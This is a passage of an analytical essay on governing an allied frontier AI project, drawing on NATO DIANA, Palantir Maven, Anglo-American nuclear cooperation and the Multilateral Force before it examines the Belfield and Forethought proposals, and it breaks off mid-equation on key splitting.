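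Critics complain that too little of DIANA's technology has reached users. This may be slightly harsh, since DIANA's first companies started only in 2024 and armed forces often take much longer than that to buy equipment. But a small company that wants to sell across the alliance has to deal with up to 32 defence ministries, each with its own budget and rules, and more grants to inventors will not change that.

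A frontier AI project could face the same difficulty. Even if a joint laboratory produced an excellent model, each member's forces would still have to test it, connect it to classified data and train people to use it. DIANA's experience supports RUSI's argument that middle powers should concentrate on deploying AI.

### How NATO bought Maven

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to use AI to search drone footage for objects of military interest. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a 2024 contract was due to extend Palantir's Maven software to thousands of users at five American commands. NATO therefore bought software that already worked and had many users.

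NATO's version of Maven combines data from many sources so that officers can follow events, select targets and plan operations without searching separate databases. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026), citing The Times, reported that NATO uses it to track Russian troops. The system was fully operational by 1 July 2026, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), which summarises a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS.

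The price NATO paid for Maven is uncertain. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a summary of a Euronews article, puts the deal at €480 million. That figure may be a confusion with the Pentagon's $480 million contract from 2024. But even a tenth of the reported price would be about three times what DIANA spent on first grants in 2026.

Buying a finished system saved time, and NATO went from contract to full operation in well under two years. It also spared the allies most of the disputes that troubled the joint fighter programmes, because they did not have to choose a lead designer, divide the factory work or agree on a specification from scratch.

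In July 2026 DIANA combined the two routes by choosing ten companies to develop AI and other software to extend Maven's capabilities, and gave each €100,000 (NATO DIANA, 2026). The companies were to demonstrate their work to NATO commands by December. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, called Maven "an open and extensible platform".

This challenge addresses the adoption deficit, because the companies work from the start with the people who would use their products. It also ties the companies to Palantir, since they would probably have to rebuild much of their software if NATO replaced Maven. The ten companies share €1 million, so the challenge does little to spread the work among members.

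### Who controls Maven

Allied Command Operations, the NATO headquarters responsible for military operations, runs Maven. The headquarters' commander has traditionally been an American general, but its staff come from across the alliance. Palantir supplies the software and is subject to American law. The other allies can influence how NATO uses Maven through the North Atlantic Council, but they have much less say over how Palantir develops it.

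European worries about this grew in October 2026, when Ukraine reported restrictions on its use of Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made interceptor drones harder to use. Ukraine blamed Washington. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the American military set the limits, and Donald Trump denied responsibility.

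Palantir then tried to reassure its European customers. Its executive Louis Mosley told Reuters that neither the company nor the American government could switch off NATO's system (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). This is plausible, because software that runs on NATO's own classified network need not depend on a connection to the supplier. But his assurance does not cover updates and repairs, which F-35 owners also need from the United States. Without updates for new weapons and new kinds of data, the system would become less useful for finding targets.

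Allies have made different choices for their own forces. Several European militaries use Maven, according to *Palantir garante que a NATO não pode ser desligada* (Gonçalves, 2026). The German armed forces do not use it, according to *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026). France has built its own system, Arcadia, and one of its intelligence services has stopped using Palantir. The Netherlands had used other Palantir software on a small scale since 2010 and was still evaluating Maven in July.

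NOS reported in July that Europe had no alternative to Maven yet. Arcadia suggests that France, at least, is trying to provide one. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reports that European defence ministries were still looking in November for ways to depend less on Palantir. NATO's purchase quickly gave the alliance a shared system, but not every member was willing to rely on the same supplier at home.

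Some critics object to how armed forces use Maven. The American military used it extensively in its 2026 attacks on Iran. Jessica Dorsey, a Dutch university lecturer, told NOS that its speed worried her, because the attackers had hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours. An ally that adopts the system has to decide whether its officers could check targets properly at that pace.

Maven also gives a rival more to worry about than DIANA does. Russia has little to fear from a €100,000 grant to a start-up, even if DIANA's acting head, Jyoti Hirani-Driver, talks of a "Defence Adoption Race". It has a more obvious reason to respond to a system that helps NATO find Russian forces faster.

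### Many small bets and one large one

An accelerator like DIANA can do useful work even if nearly all its companies fail, because it backs many of them with a small sum each. If, for illustration, each of DIANA's 150 companies had a 2% chance of producing something that an armed force adopts, and their chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 95%. On average, three companies would succeed.

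A frontier AI project would not have this protection. Most of its money would go into one cluster and a few training runs, and a bad technical decision could waste a year. Dividing the budget among 150 laboratories would not solve the problem, because each would have far too little computing power to reach the frontier.

Small bets also cause less political friction within an alliance. A government hardly notices when DIANA rejects one of its start-ups, and others can apply the next year. DIANA can give many countries a share of its activity at little cost. In June 2026 its board approved a budget that included five new test centres in Romania alone, according to Romania Insider's *Romania strengthens position in NATO’s innovation network* (2026). A frontier project has far fewer sites and senior posts to hand out, so its members would be more likely to fight over them, as the Eurofighter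 partners fought over design leadership and factory work.

DIANA's loose supervision would not suit a large project either. NATO's auditors found that DIANA paid grants in advance without asking companies for financial reports, and that its grant agreements had no audit clause. DIANA agreed to require more reporting, but pointed out that companies mostly use the first grant to take part in the programme, where its staff can see whether they turn up and make progress. That is a fair defence for a €100,000 grant, but members of a frontier project would be risking billions on a single laboratory and would need auditors who could inspect its accounts and computing records during the work.

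## Sharing nuclear weapons within an alliance, 1943 to 1968

Some supporters of an allied AI project expect the first country to develop frontier AI to dominate the rest. No government believed that about flying the first Typhoon or F-35. If these supporters are right, the aircraft programmes and DIANA's start-ups may be poor guides to how allies would behave. A government might share more readily because it fears losing a decisive race, or share less because it fears what a partner could later do with the result.

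Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. Britain, Canada and the United States worked together on the first atomic bomb from 1943, but the United States ended the cooperation in 1946. In the 1960s it proposed that NATO allies jointly own a fleet armed with nuclear missiles, then abandoned the idea before any ships were built for it.

### How Britain lost its early lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Other scientists had assumed it would take tons. By July 1941 a British committee had concluded that a bomb could be built, perhaps within two years. The Americans were further behind. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in August to ask why nobody had responded to the committee's reports,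 he found that the official in charge had locked them in a safe.

In October 1941, Franklin Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill to suggest that their countries coordinate their atomic bomb research or even conduct it jointly. Churchill did not reply until December, and the two projects stayed separate. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep the research secret. They also worried that the United States might withdraw from Europe after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone.

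Within a year the positions had reversed. The US Army was funding a huge programme, the Manhattan Project, and its scientific leaders thought they could manage without the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Britain's work, warned Churchill in July 1942 that this work was "a dwindling asset". Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, reckoned the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work" and should share no more than it had to. In December Roosevelt restricted what the British could see. Britain stopped sending scientists, and the Americans stopped sharing anything.

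British officials then estimated that building their own bomb would cost up to about £70 million, require 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and probably take too long to affect the war in Europe. They unanimously recommended approaching the Americans again. By then American scientists had decided that a few British physicists would be useful after all, and Churchill pressed Roosevelt until he agreed to renew the exchange. Britain rejoined on much weaker terms than it could have had in 1941. A government that waited to join an AI project until its partner was far ahead would probably also get weaker terms.

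### What the Quebec Agreement promised

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it unless both agreed. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get from atomic energy after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work, although Canada had not signed.

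The agreement let members of the committee and their immediate advisers see everything, and it let scientists exchange information with others working on the same part of the problem. Partners could exchange information about the design and operation of large plants only under special arrangements that the committee approved. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the agreement's loose wording to confine his foreign colleagues to separate parts of the project. The committee met only eight times in two years.

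Britain formally had a veto over the use of the bomb. In July 1945 its representative, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, agreed to the use of nuclear weapons against Japan, and the committee recorded this as its own decision. Because Britain did not object, it is unknown whether a refusal would have stopped the United States.

The ban on telling third parties had a more obvious effect. Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French reactor patents. The United States and Canada found out in 1944 and objected, and Britain broke its promise.

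### What Britain and Canada gave and received

James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, led the British scientists and tried to meet every request Groves made. One team worked in New York on separating uranium isotopes in gas form, and Oliphant led another at Berkeley that worked on separating them with magnets. Others joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, where four of them became group leaders.

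Canada supplied uranium and housed the Montreal Laboratory, a joint project with Britain on reactor design. The two countries paid for a reactor at Chalk River in Ontario, and the United States provided the heavy water. But the Americans would not share data from their own production reactors or tell the Montreal scientists how to separate plutonium, which can fuel a bomb as uranium can. Britain therefore came out of the war with serious gaps in its knowledge of plutonium, although it had a lot of expertise in bomb design.

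Britain set aside a serious national programme for a joint one, as the inner claim predicts. But it did so during a world war, when it lacked the resources for both, and it never gave up its ambition to have its own nuclear weapons. In May 1943 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, told the Americans plainly that Britain wanted them after the war. Canada had the reactors and uranium to try for a bomb later and chose not to, but it had no bomb programme to give up, so its restraint is weak evidence of what joint programmes do.

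### Soviet spies in the project

Soviet intelligence had penetrated the British work before that work became part of a joint project. John Cairncross, a British official, gave Moscow the 1941 committee's report. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked for Peierls in Birmingham, went to Los Alamos with the British mission and passed on details of the bomb's design. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, spied while working at the Montreal Laboratory.

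Ursula Kuczynski, a Soviet agent in England, reported the contents of the Quebec Agreement to Moscow sixteen days after it was signed, probably from information that Fuchs gave her. The agreement remained secret from the US Congress's atomic energy committee, whose members would later decide its fate, until May 1947.

The joint project gave Soviet agents more ways to infiltrate it, and the United States had to rely on British vetting of Fuchs. But some of the Soviet sources at Los Alamos were Americans, including the physicist Theodore Hall. A purely American project would probably have leaked too, though perhaps less.

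Soviet leaders started a small atomic bomb programme during the war, partly because of what their spies reported, and the American bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 led them to make it an urgent priority. Four years later they tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. But there is little sign that British and Canadian participation alarmed them more than a purely American bomb would have. Including allies in the project seems to have helped the Soviet Union more than it provoked it. Even with a stolen design, Soviet engineers had to spend years building reactors and processing plants, whereas a spy who stole an AI model's weights would have a finished product.

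### How the partnership ended

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a further note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. Under this note, published as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), "full collaboration" would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the atomic project.) The two leaders also rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control of it.

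Roosevelt told almost nobody about the note and died the following April. When the British mentioned it that June, American officials could not find their copy. Someone had filed it among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently thinking that tube alloys had to do with guns or boilers. The British sent a photocopy, but Groves doubted it was genuine.

In November 1945 Harry Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a new statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, they soon disagreed about what the words meant. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work at home during the war and was entitled to help with building plants. Truman replied that he had meant only basic science and that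 nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

American officials had other objections. A new agreement might have to go on the United Nations' public register of treaties, which could embarrass them while they were negotiating there on international control. They also disliked helping to build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, made it illegal to give most nuclear information to any foreign country, including allies. Congress passed it without knowing about the Hyde Park promise. The exposure of Nunn May earlier that year had already made it politically very difficult to share secrets with Britain. When the Act took effect, British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written a few days before.

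Britain's one good bargaining counter was uranium ore. Since July 1946 it had split new ore equally with the United States, and it was piling up far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, Arneson explains, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, which the Americans interpreted more narrowly than Britain would have liked. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's veto over the use of American weapons, which had infuriated members of Congress when they learned of it.

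Britain and the F-35 partners both depended on decisions in Washington. Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme after a dispute over a Russian weapon. The British government had done nothing comparable, but it lost access because an American president had made promises in secret and his successor and Congress didn't feel bound by them. Any ally that gave up a national AI programme in return for access would want the promise in a treaty approved by the lead nation's legislature, though a later legislature could still change the law.

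### Britain's own bomb

Attlee and a small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. Britain would probably have wanted its own weapons even without the McMahon Act, which is usually blamed for the decision. Cherwell had stated the aim in 1943, and Britain had decided to build large plutonium reactors by early 1946, months before Congress passed the Act. But the Act did cause deep resentment in London, and it removed the best argument for waiting.

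Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test. The Soviet Union had only spied on the joint project, but it tested a bomb three years before Britain, which had helped to run the project. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month after Britain's first test, so Britain was again years behind.

The United States and Britain resumed nuclear cooperation once Britain had less need of it. In November 1957 Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb of its own design. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a month earlier, and the US government had become more interested in what its allies could contribute. Congress amended the McMahon Act, and on 3 July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange nuclear technology and materials. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan,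 called it "the Great Prize".

The agreement made Britain's national force cheaper and better but did not replace it. From 1968 British submarines carried American Polaris missiles with British warheads. Britain had regained access partly by proving that it could manage without American help. A member of a joint AI project might therefore keep its national programme going just to preserve its bargaining position, even if the project was meant to persuade members to drop theirs.

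### A NATO fleet with nuclear missiles

The United States later considered sharing nuclear weapons with many more allies, mainly because of West Germany. By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. Allied forces trained with aircraft and missiles that could deliver some of them, but the Americans would keep control of the weapons unless the president released them in a war. France tested a nuclear bomb that year, and officials in both blocs feared that West Germany might want one next.

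West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, but some of its politicians resented being treated as second-class allies. In February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that eight more countries could have the bomb within ten years.

The Multilateral Force (MLF) was meant to give allies a share in nuclear weapons without giving any of them a bomb of its own. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, traces it from its first announcement to NATO in December 1960 to its public presentation by John F. Kennedy and Macmillan two years later. At first it could have included bombers and submarines, but in February 1963 Kennedy chose surface ships. Critics thought these would be easier to sink than submarines. Kennedy replied that only the United States could build enough submarines and train their crews, so a submarine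 fleet would have left the Europeans with little to do.

By 1964 the plan was for a fleet carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Members would jointly own the ships, missiles and warheads, and each ship would have a crew from several countries so that no government could take a ship for itself. West Germany was willing to pay 40% of the cost. These details come from a speech by the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1964). Zorin was attacking the plan, but the British delegate who answered him did not dispute these details.

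### Who could fire the missiles

The United States would have kept a veto over firing. Its diplomats said that West Germany would have a finger on the safety catch but not on the trigger, meaning it could help prevent a launch but not order one. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964), Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, in December 1964 that members without nuclear weapons would have no custody of the warheads and could not even repair them.

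But the Americans were vague about what might happen later. Lyndon Johnson had said in November 1963 that an "evolution towards European control" was possible as Europe united. Some officials wanted to leave room for a future European federation with a nuclear force of its own. This possibility helped interest European governments but also gave Moscow a reason to doubt that the veto would last.

The US Navy tested mixed crews on a destroyer, the USS *Biddle*, later renamed *Claude V. Ricketts*. From June 1964 until the end of 1965, about half its crew were Americans, and the rest came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. Paul Nitze, the American navy secretary, called the trial a success. Sailors from seven countries had run a warship together, as three countries later ran a swarm of drones in the AUKUS trials. But the destroyer carried no Polaris missiles,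 and the trial did not address the allies' main disagreements, which were about who would give the order to fire.

### What Moscow said in public and in private

Zorin made the fullest Soviet case against the force at Geneva on 2 July 1964. He asked why West Germany would pay 40% of the force's cost just to be able to stop the Americans from firing. If that were all it wanted, he said, the plan would belong in Erasmus's *In Praise of Folly*. He also asked why, if the United States was giving nothing away, the State Department had told Congress that the force might require changes to the McMahon Act. He complained that one of two West German lieutenants on the *Biddle* was serving with the missiles.

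Zorin mainly feared what would follow, because he expected West Germany to shed its nuclear limits as it had shed most of the limits on its conventional forces since 1954. According to Alberque, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had been more specific in April 1963, predicting that West Germany would first try to replace unanimity with majority voting, which would remove the American veto.

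Britain's delegate, Sir Paul Mason, answered that the Soviet Union should first sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, since any NATO force would then have to comply with it. His argument was reasonable but assumed that both sides would interpret the treaty the same way.

Gromyko was harsher in his December talk with Rusk. He called the MLF a "hostile act" and said that Moscow could not rely on technical safeguards, because a government could change its policy and then change the safeguards. But he also said that the force would make no military difference. After two world wars, he was worried about German access to nuclear weapons.

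In October 1963 Nikita Khrushchev privately told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear arrangements if a treaty kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected strongly. In a speech of November 1964, printed in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018), Gomułka recalled that Khrushchev had thought the MLF might help, because it would tie West Germany to the United States and make a West German bomb less likely. Gomułka may have exaggerated, since he was listing the mistakes of Khrushchev, who had fallen from power a month earlier, but the 1963 message supports his account.

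The Soviet Union also had trouble with sharing. It had promised to help China acquire nuclear weapons, according to *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025), but the two countries quarrelled, Moscow withdrew its help, and China tested its own bomb in October 1964.

This evidence gives only limited support to the outer claim. The plan alarmed Soviet officials and their allies, who threatened to respond, but they never had to show what their response would be because the United States abandoned the force before creating it. They also objected much more to one member than to the alliance's combined strength. A rival's reaction to an AI project might likewise depend heavily on which countries were allowed to join.

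### Why the United States dropped the plan

The allies could not agree on the MLF. France opposed it because it would have strengthened American leadership and drawn West Germany away from Paris. Britain did not want West Germany to have access to nuclear weapons and proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, to which it would contribute most of its bombers and its Polaris submarines. Johnson, now president, concluded that the British and the West Germans would never accept the same scheme. Neither force was created, and the West German politician Franz Josef Strauss said that the British proposal had defeated the MLF.

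In December 1964 Johnson ordered his officials to stop pressing the allies to join the force, then leaked the order to a newspaper to make it public. Some officials kept promoting the force anyway. In 1965 McNamara proposed a simpler alternative, a committee in which allies could discuss how NATO would use nuclear weapons. It became the permanent Nuclear Planning Group at the end of 1966, with a seat for West Germany.

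Historians disagree about which cause mattered most. Alberque stresses a mixture of political, military and technical problems. Miller (2015) describes two other explanations for why American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons became stricter between 1964 and 1968. One is that both superpowers wanted to limit their allies' independence. The other is that the treaty, though worldwide in form, was mostly meant to stop West Germany and India from getting nuclear weapons.

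China's nuclear test is another candidate. Three months later, a committee advising Johnson called for "energetic and comprehensive steps" against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*.

The order of events suggests that the MLF was failing before it became useful as a concession. Johnson stopped pushing for it almost two years before he reached a deal with Moscow. Soviet protests probably made him less willing to rescue the plan, but he might well have let it lapse without them.

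### The bargain over Articles I and II

Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". Under Article II, other states promise not to receive or make them.

The first American draft of the non-proliferation treaty, in August 1965, banned only transfers of nuclear weapons into a country's "national control", which left room for a jointly owned fleet such as the MLF. The Soviet draft of September went further and would have stopped states without nuclear weapons from taking part in owning, controlling or using them. American officials feared that this would also outlaw what NATO was already doing. That October Spurgeon Keeny, of the White House staff, saw a possible trade in which Moscow would accept NATO's existing arrangements if Washington gave up the MLF.

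They made roughly that trade in New York in September 1966. The Soviet negotiators dropped their wording on "participation" and "access", and the Americans accepted wording that ruled out transfers to groups of states as well as to single states. In Washington the same week, the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson that nobody still expected a "hardware solution", meaning shared weapons.

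| Arrangement | What allies without nuclear weapons could do | Position under the 1966 bargain |
|---|---|---|
| American weapons stored in Europe | Train to deliver them, but receive them only in a war | Allowed |
| Nuclear Planning Group | Discuss strategy and targets | Allowed |
| Multilateral Force | Own warheads jointly and help to block a launch | Banned |
| National nuclear force | Fire without anyone's permission | Banned |

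The treaty does not mention NATO. The American and Soviet governments agreed that whatever it did not prohibit was permitted, and that the treaty would no longer apply in a general war. Washington gave Moscow its interpretation in writing in April 1967, and Soviet negotiators did not contradict it. Alberque, who worked for NATO when he wrote his study, takes this as Soviet acceptance and rejects Russia's 2015 complaint that NATO's arrangements break the treaty. But the acceptance was limited, because Gromyko had reserved the right to raise nuclear consultation within NATO again.

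Ending the MLF removed a large obstacle to the treaty, but the negotiators still argued about inspections until early 1968. The treaty opened for signature that July.

West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and never built a bomb. Its foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, had suggested in 1965 that the Multilateral Force (MLF) or something like it would allow his country to renounce national nuclear weapons, according to an American memorandum published by the National Security Archive. West Germany settled instead for American protection and a voice in planning. This is encouraging for the inner claim, because it suggests that a member may be satisfied with less than joint ownership. But West Germany had already renounced making the bomb and depended on American troops for its defence, so it had less choice than most governments would have about AI.

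Allies with more freedom behaved differently. Britain and France kept their own nuclear weapons. Italy fitted a cruiser with launchers for Polaris missiles, which the Americans never supplied, and then developed its own ballistic missile. It ended the missile programme only when it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

On the day the treaty opened for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would hold talks on limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. Lawrence Weiler, who worked on the treaty for the American government, says in the Arms Control Association's *Lawrence Weiler* that the two events were connected, because the Soviet Union would not discuss those weapons until it knew that West Germany would not have nuclear weapons of its own. If Weiler is right, the MLF might have harmed the United States most by putting arms control talks at risk,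 even if the Soviet Union had built no extra missiles in response.

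## Proposals for an allied frontier AI project

The argument over NATO's nuclear fleet was mostly about who could fire the missiles. A joint AI project raises a similar question about who may run the model. Of the four most detailed plans researchers have proposed, two would give the United States the final say or most of the votes, and the other two would exclude it, partly to protect the members from American pressure.

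### A partnership led by Washington

Belfield wrote his paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. The allies in his proposed partnership would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU members of NATO, such as the Netherlands or France. Several have something the project would need. The Dutch company ASML makes machines for producing advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and Canada and France have cheap electricity for data centres.

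He gets some facts about the F-35, his closest model, wrong. He gives its "initial R&D cost" as $400 billion and compares this with the cost of a computing cluster for a training run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations. In 2006, GAO put the aircraft's development cost at $41.5 billion, about a tenth as much. His figure is closer to the cost of developing the F-35 and buying the whole American fleet. He also omits Italy and Turkey from his list of partners.

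The cost error makes the F-35 look like a precedent for sharing a much larger bill. The eight partners together paid about $4.5 billion, or 11%, of the development cost. The same share of a $400 billion project would be about $44 billion, and the F-35 is no evidence that allies would pay that much for a project Washington controls.

Belfield's project would grow in five phases.

1. The governments agree on a pilot, its funding, its site and its commercial partners. Other buyers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the project promises in advance to buy the next one.
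2. The project builds a cluster, probably in the United States, and trains one frontier model, with risk assessments and safety tests throughout. Members get access to the model.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for a larger cluster and a new model. They decide whether to continue roughly every one to two years.
4. The remaining private and national frontier projects join. Governments would not ban them, but chip makers would sell their best chips to the joint project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else.
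5. The project makes agreements with adversaries, which might include inspections like those in arms control treaties.

Paying in stages suits cautious governments because they can stop after the pilot, but each payment also gives them another chance to delay the project. Britain's late budget held up the GCAP fighter for half a year, and a similar delay to an AI project could use up a quarter to a half of a phase.

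Because the United States would make the decisions, the allies' main protection would be the right to withdraw. That right would protect them most at the beginning, when the United States still needed their money and their help with chips. By the fourth phase the project might be the only buyer of the best chips, so an ally that left would lose the model and have no good way to train another. Belfield thinks the allies could strengthen their position by threatening to start their own project, but he calls this "very much a second-best alternative" and doubts that Japan or South Korea could do without American military protection.

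He compares the allied project with leaving frontier AI to private companies or to a single government, and ranks the three on seven properties.

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied project | One government | Private companies |
| Security against theft | One government | Allied project | Private companies |
| Avoiding rivalry, conflict and misuse (three separate properties) | Allied project | Private companies | One government |
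| Feasibility | Private companies | One government | Allied project |

Belfield ranks the allied project first on five of seven properties and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to a debate rather than a result. They do not show how large the differences are. The other six properties also depend on feasibility, since a project that never starts cannot be safe or legitimate.

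The table and the decision rule are in some tension. Belfield expects less misuse partly because several governments would be involved in decisions, but he also expects one of them to decide. He answers that Washington would have to keep most allies reasonably content or they would leave. This is plausible for the early phases but less so for the later ones.

Members could use the model in two ways. They could send queries to the project's computers, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model for local users. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the model or trained it to do certain dangerous things. Their job would be harder than that of nuclear inspectors, who can weigh uranium to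 see whether any is missing, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

Security measures would probably slow the project down. Belfield uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which only the top two levels protect against determined states. In 2024 no AI company met the third level. Reaching the top of the scale might mean intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel and work in cramped rooms without windows or personal phones. He expects this to make recruitment harder and research slower, in addition to any delay from having partners.

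### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought published its plan for an allied project in January 2026 and described it as work in progress. The project, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

The project's nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their importance to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite being home to TSMC, because Forethought wants to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. China's membership could make it hard for the allies to use the project openly for their defence, since Chinese officials might sit on its board.

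The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, an average of less than 2% each. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models without permission. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals.

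Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and one or more existing AI companies would do the technical work under contract. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight smaller founders would have to contribute at least $150 billion to a run of that size.

Votes are proportional to equity, but only countries can vote. A simple majority settles ordinary matters, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what principles it should follow.

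### How the votes add up

Suppose first that governments hold all the equity and all of it carries votes. A major decision then needs 66.7% of the votes. The United States has 52%, so it needs another 14.7%, and the other founders have 15%. If all nine founders agree, they pass the threshold by only 0.3 percentage points. If one founder of average size refuses, the others need votes from non-founding governments. No major decision can pass without the United States, because all the other governments together have only 48%.

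Shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies buy the whole 23% and a major decision still needs two-thirds of all the equity, the United States needs the same 14.7 points from others. If a major decision instead needs two-thirds of the votes that members can cast, the threshold falls to two-thirds of 77, or 51.3 points, and the United States could pass it alone with its 52.

If *x*% of the equity carries no votes, the American share of the remaining votes is 52 / (100 − *x*), which reaches two-thirds when *x* is 22. The table shows the result if non-voting shares are not counted.

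| Equity that carries no votes | Points left in the count | American share | Further points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| The 23%, if companies buy all of it | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | None |

It is unclear whether the 10% would carry votes, because countries in good standing need not be members and the draft treaty reserves influence over decisions for members. If those shares do not count, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 percentage points to give the United States two-thirds of the votes. If unsold shares do not count either, the United States could have two-thirds on the project's first day, before any of the 23% is sold.

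Under the founders' consent rule in the main proposal, the United States would need five other founders to agree, however many votes it had. But the draft treaty at the end of the plan omits this rule. It requires only a two-thirds "vote share" for major decisions and has no rule for how company shares count. Changes to the treaty are also major decisions, so on one reading the United States could rewrite the whole agreement alone. This is probably an oversight in an unfinished draft, because Forethought wants to stop any single country from controlling the most powerful AI.

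Intelsat's founders chose a safer voting formula, under which the United States always needed some allied support for important decisions, whatever its own share. According to Forethought's history of the organisation, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members. For some of these, the allied requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. An AI treaty could also require a fixed number of allied votes, and companies' shareholdings would then matter much less.

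Intelsat's first rules were temporary. The allies accepted weak terms in 1964 partly because they expected the American technological lead to shrink, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. Forethought's proposal would likewise replace its interim treaty within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But allies could not count on better terms the second time, because the United States would have less reason to make concessions if its lead in AI grew.

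### Off switches and divided weights

Voting rules protect the smaller members only if the largest one obeys them. Forethought is particularly worried that the United States might seize the data centres once the project has built AGI, and suggests two technical safeguards.

One proposal is to put half the computing capacity in the United States and half in the other founding countries, with off switches that the leaders of all nine founding countries can use. If the United States disabled the switches on its own soil, its allies could still turn off the data centres on theirs, cutting the project's computing power by up to half. This would not undo a US seizure of the project, but it might make one much less attractive.

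Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use the switches alone. If so, any of nine governments could shut down a system that the others relied on for their defence, perhaps during a war. If six had to agree, no government could do this alone, but the United States would need only three allies on its side to keep the machines running.

The second safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody can decrypt them unless six of the nine agree. A standard way to do this, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, is to split the key that unlocks the weights. The key is a very large number, *k*. The project picks five other numbers at random and forms the equation

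*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sup>3</sup> + *a*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sup>4</sup> + *a*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sup>5</sup>

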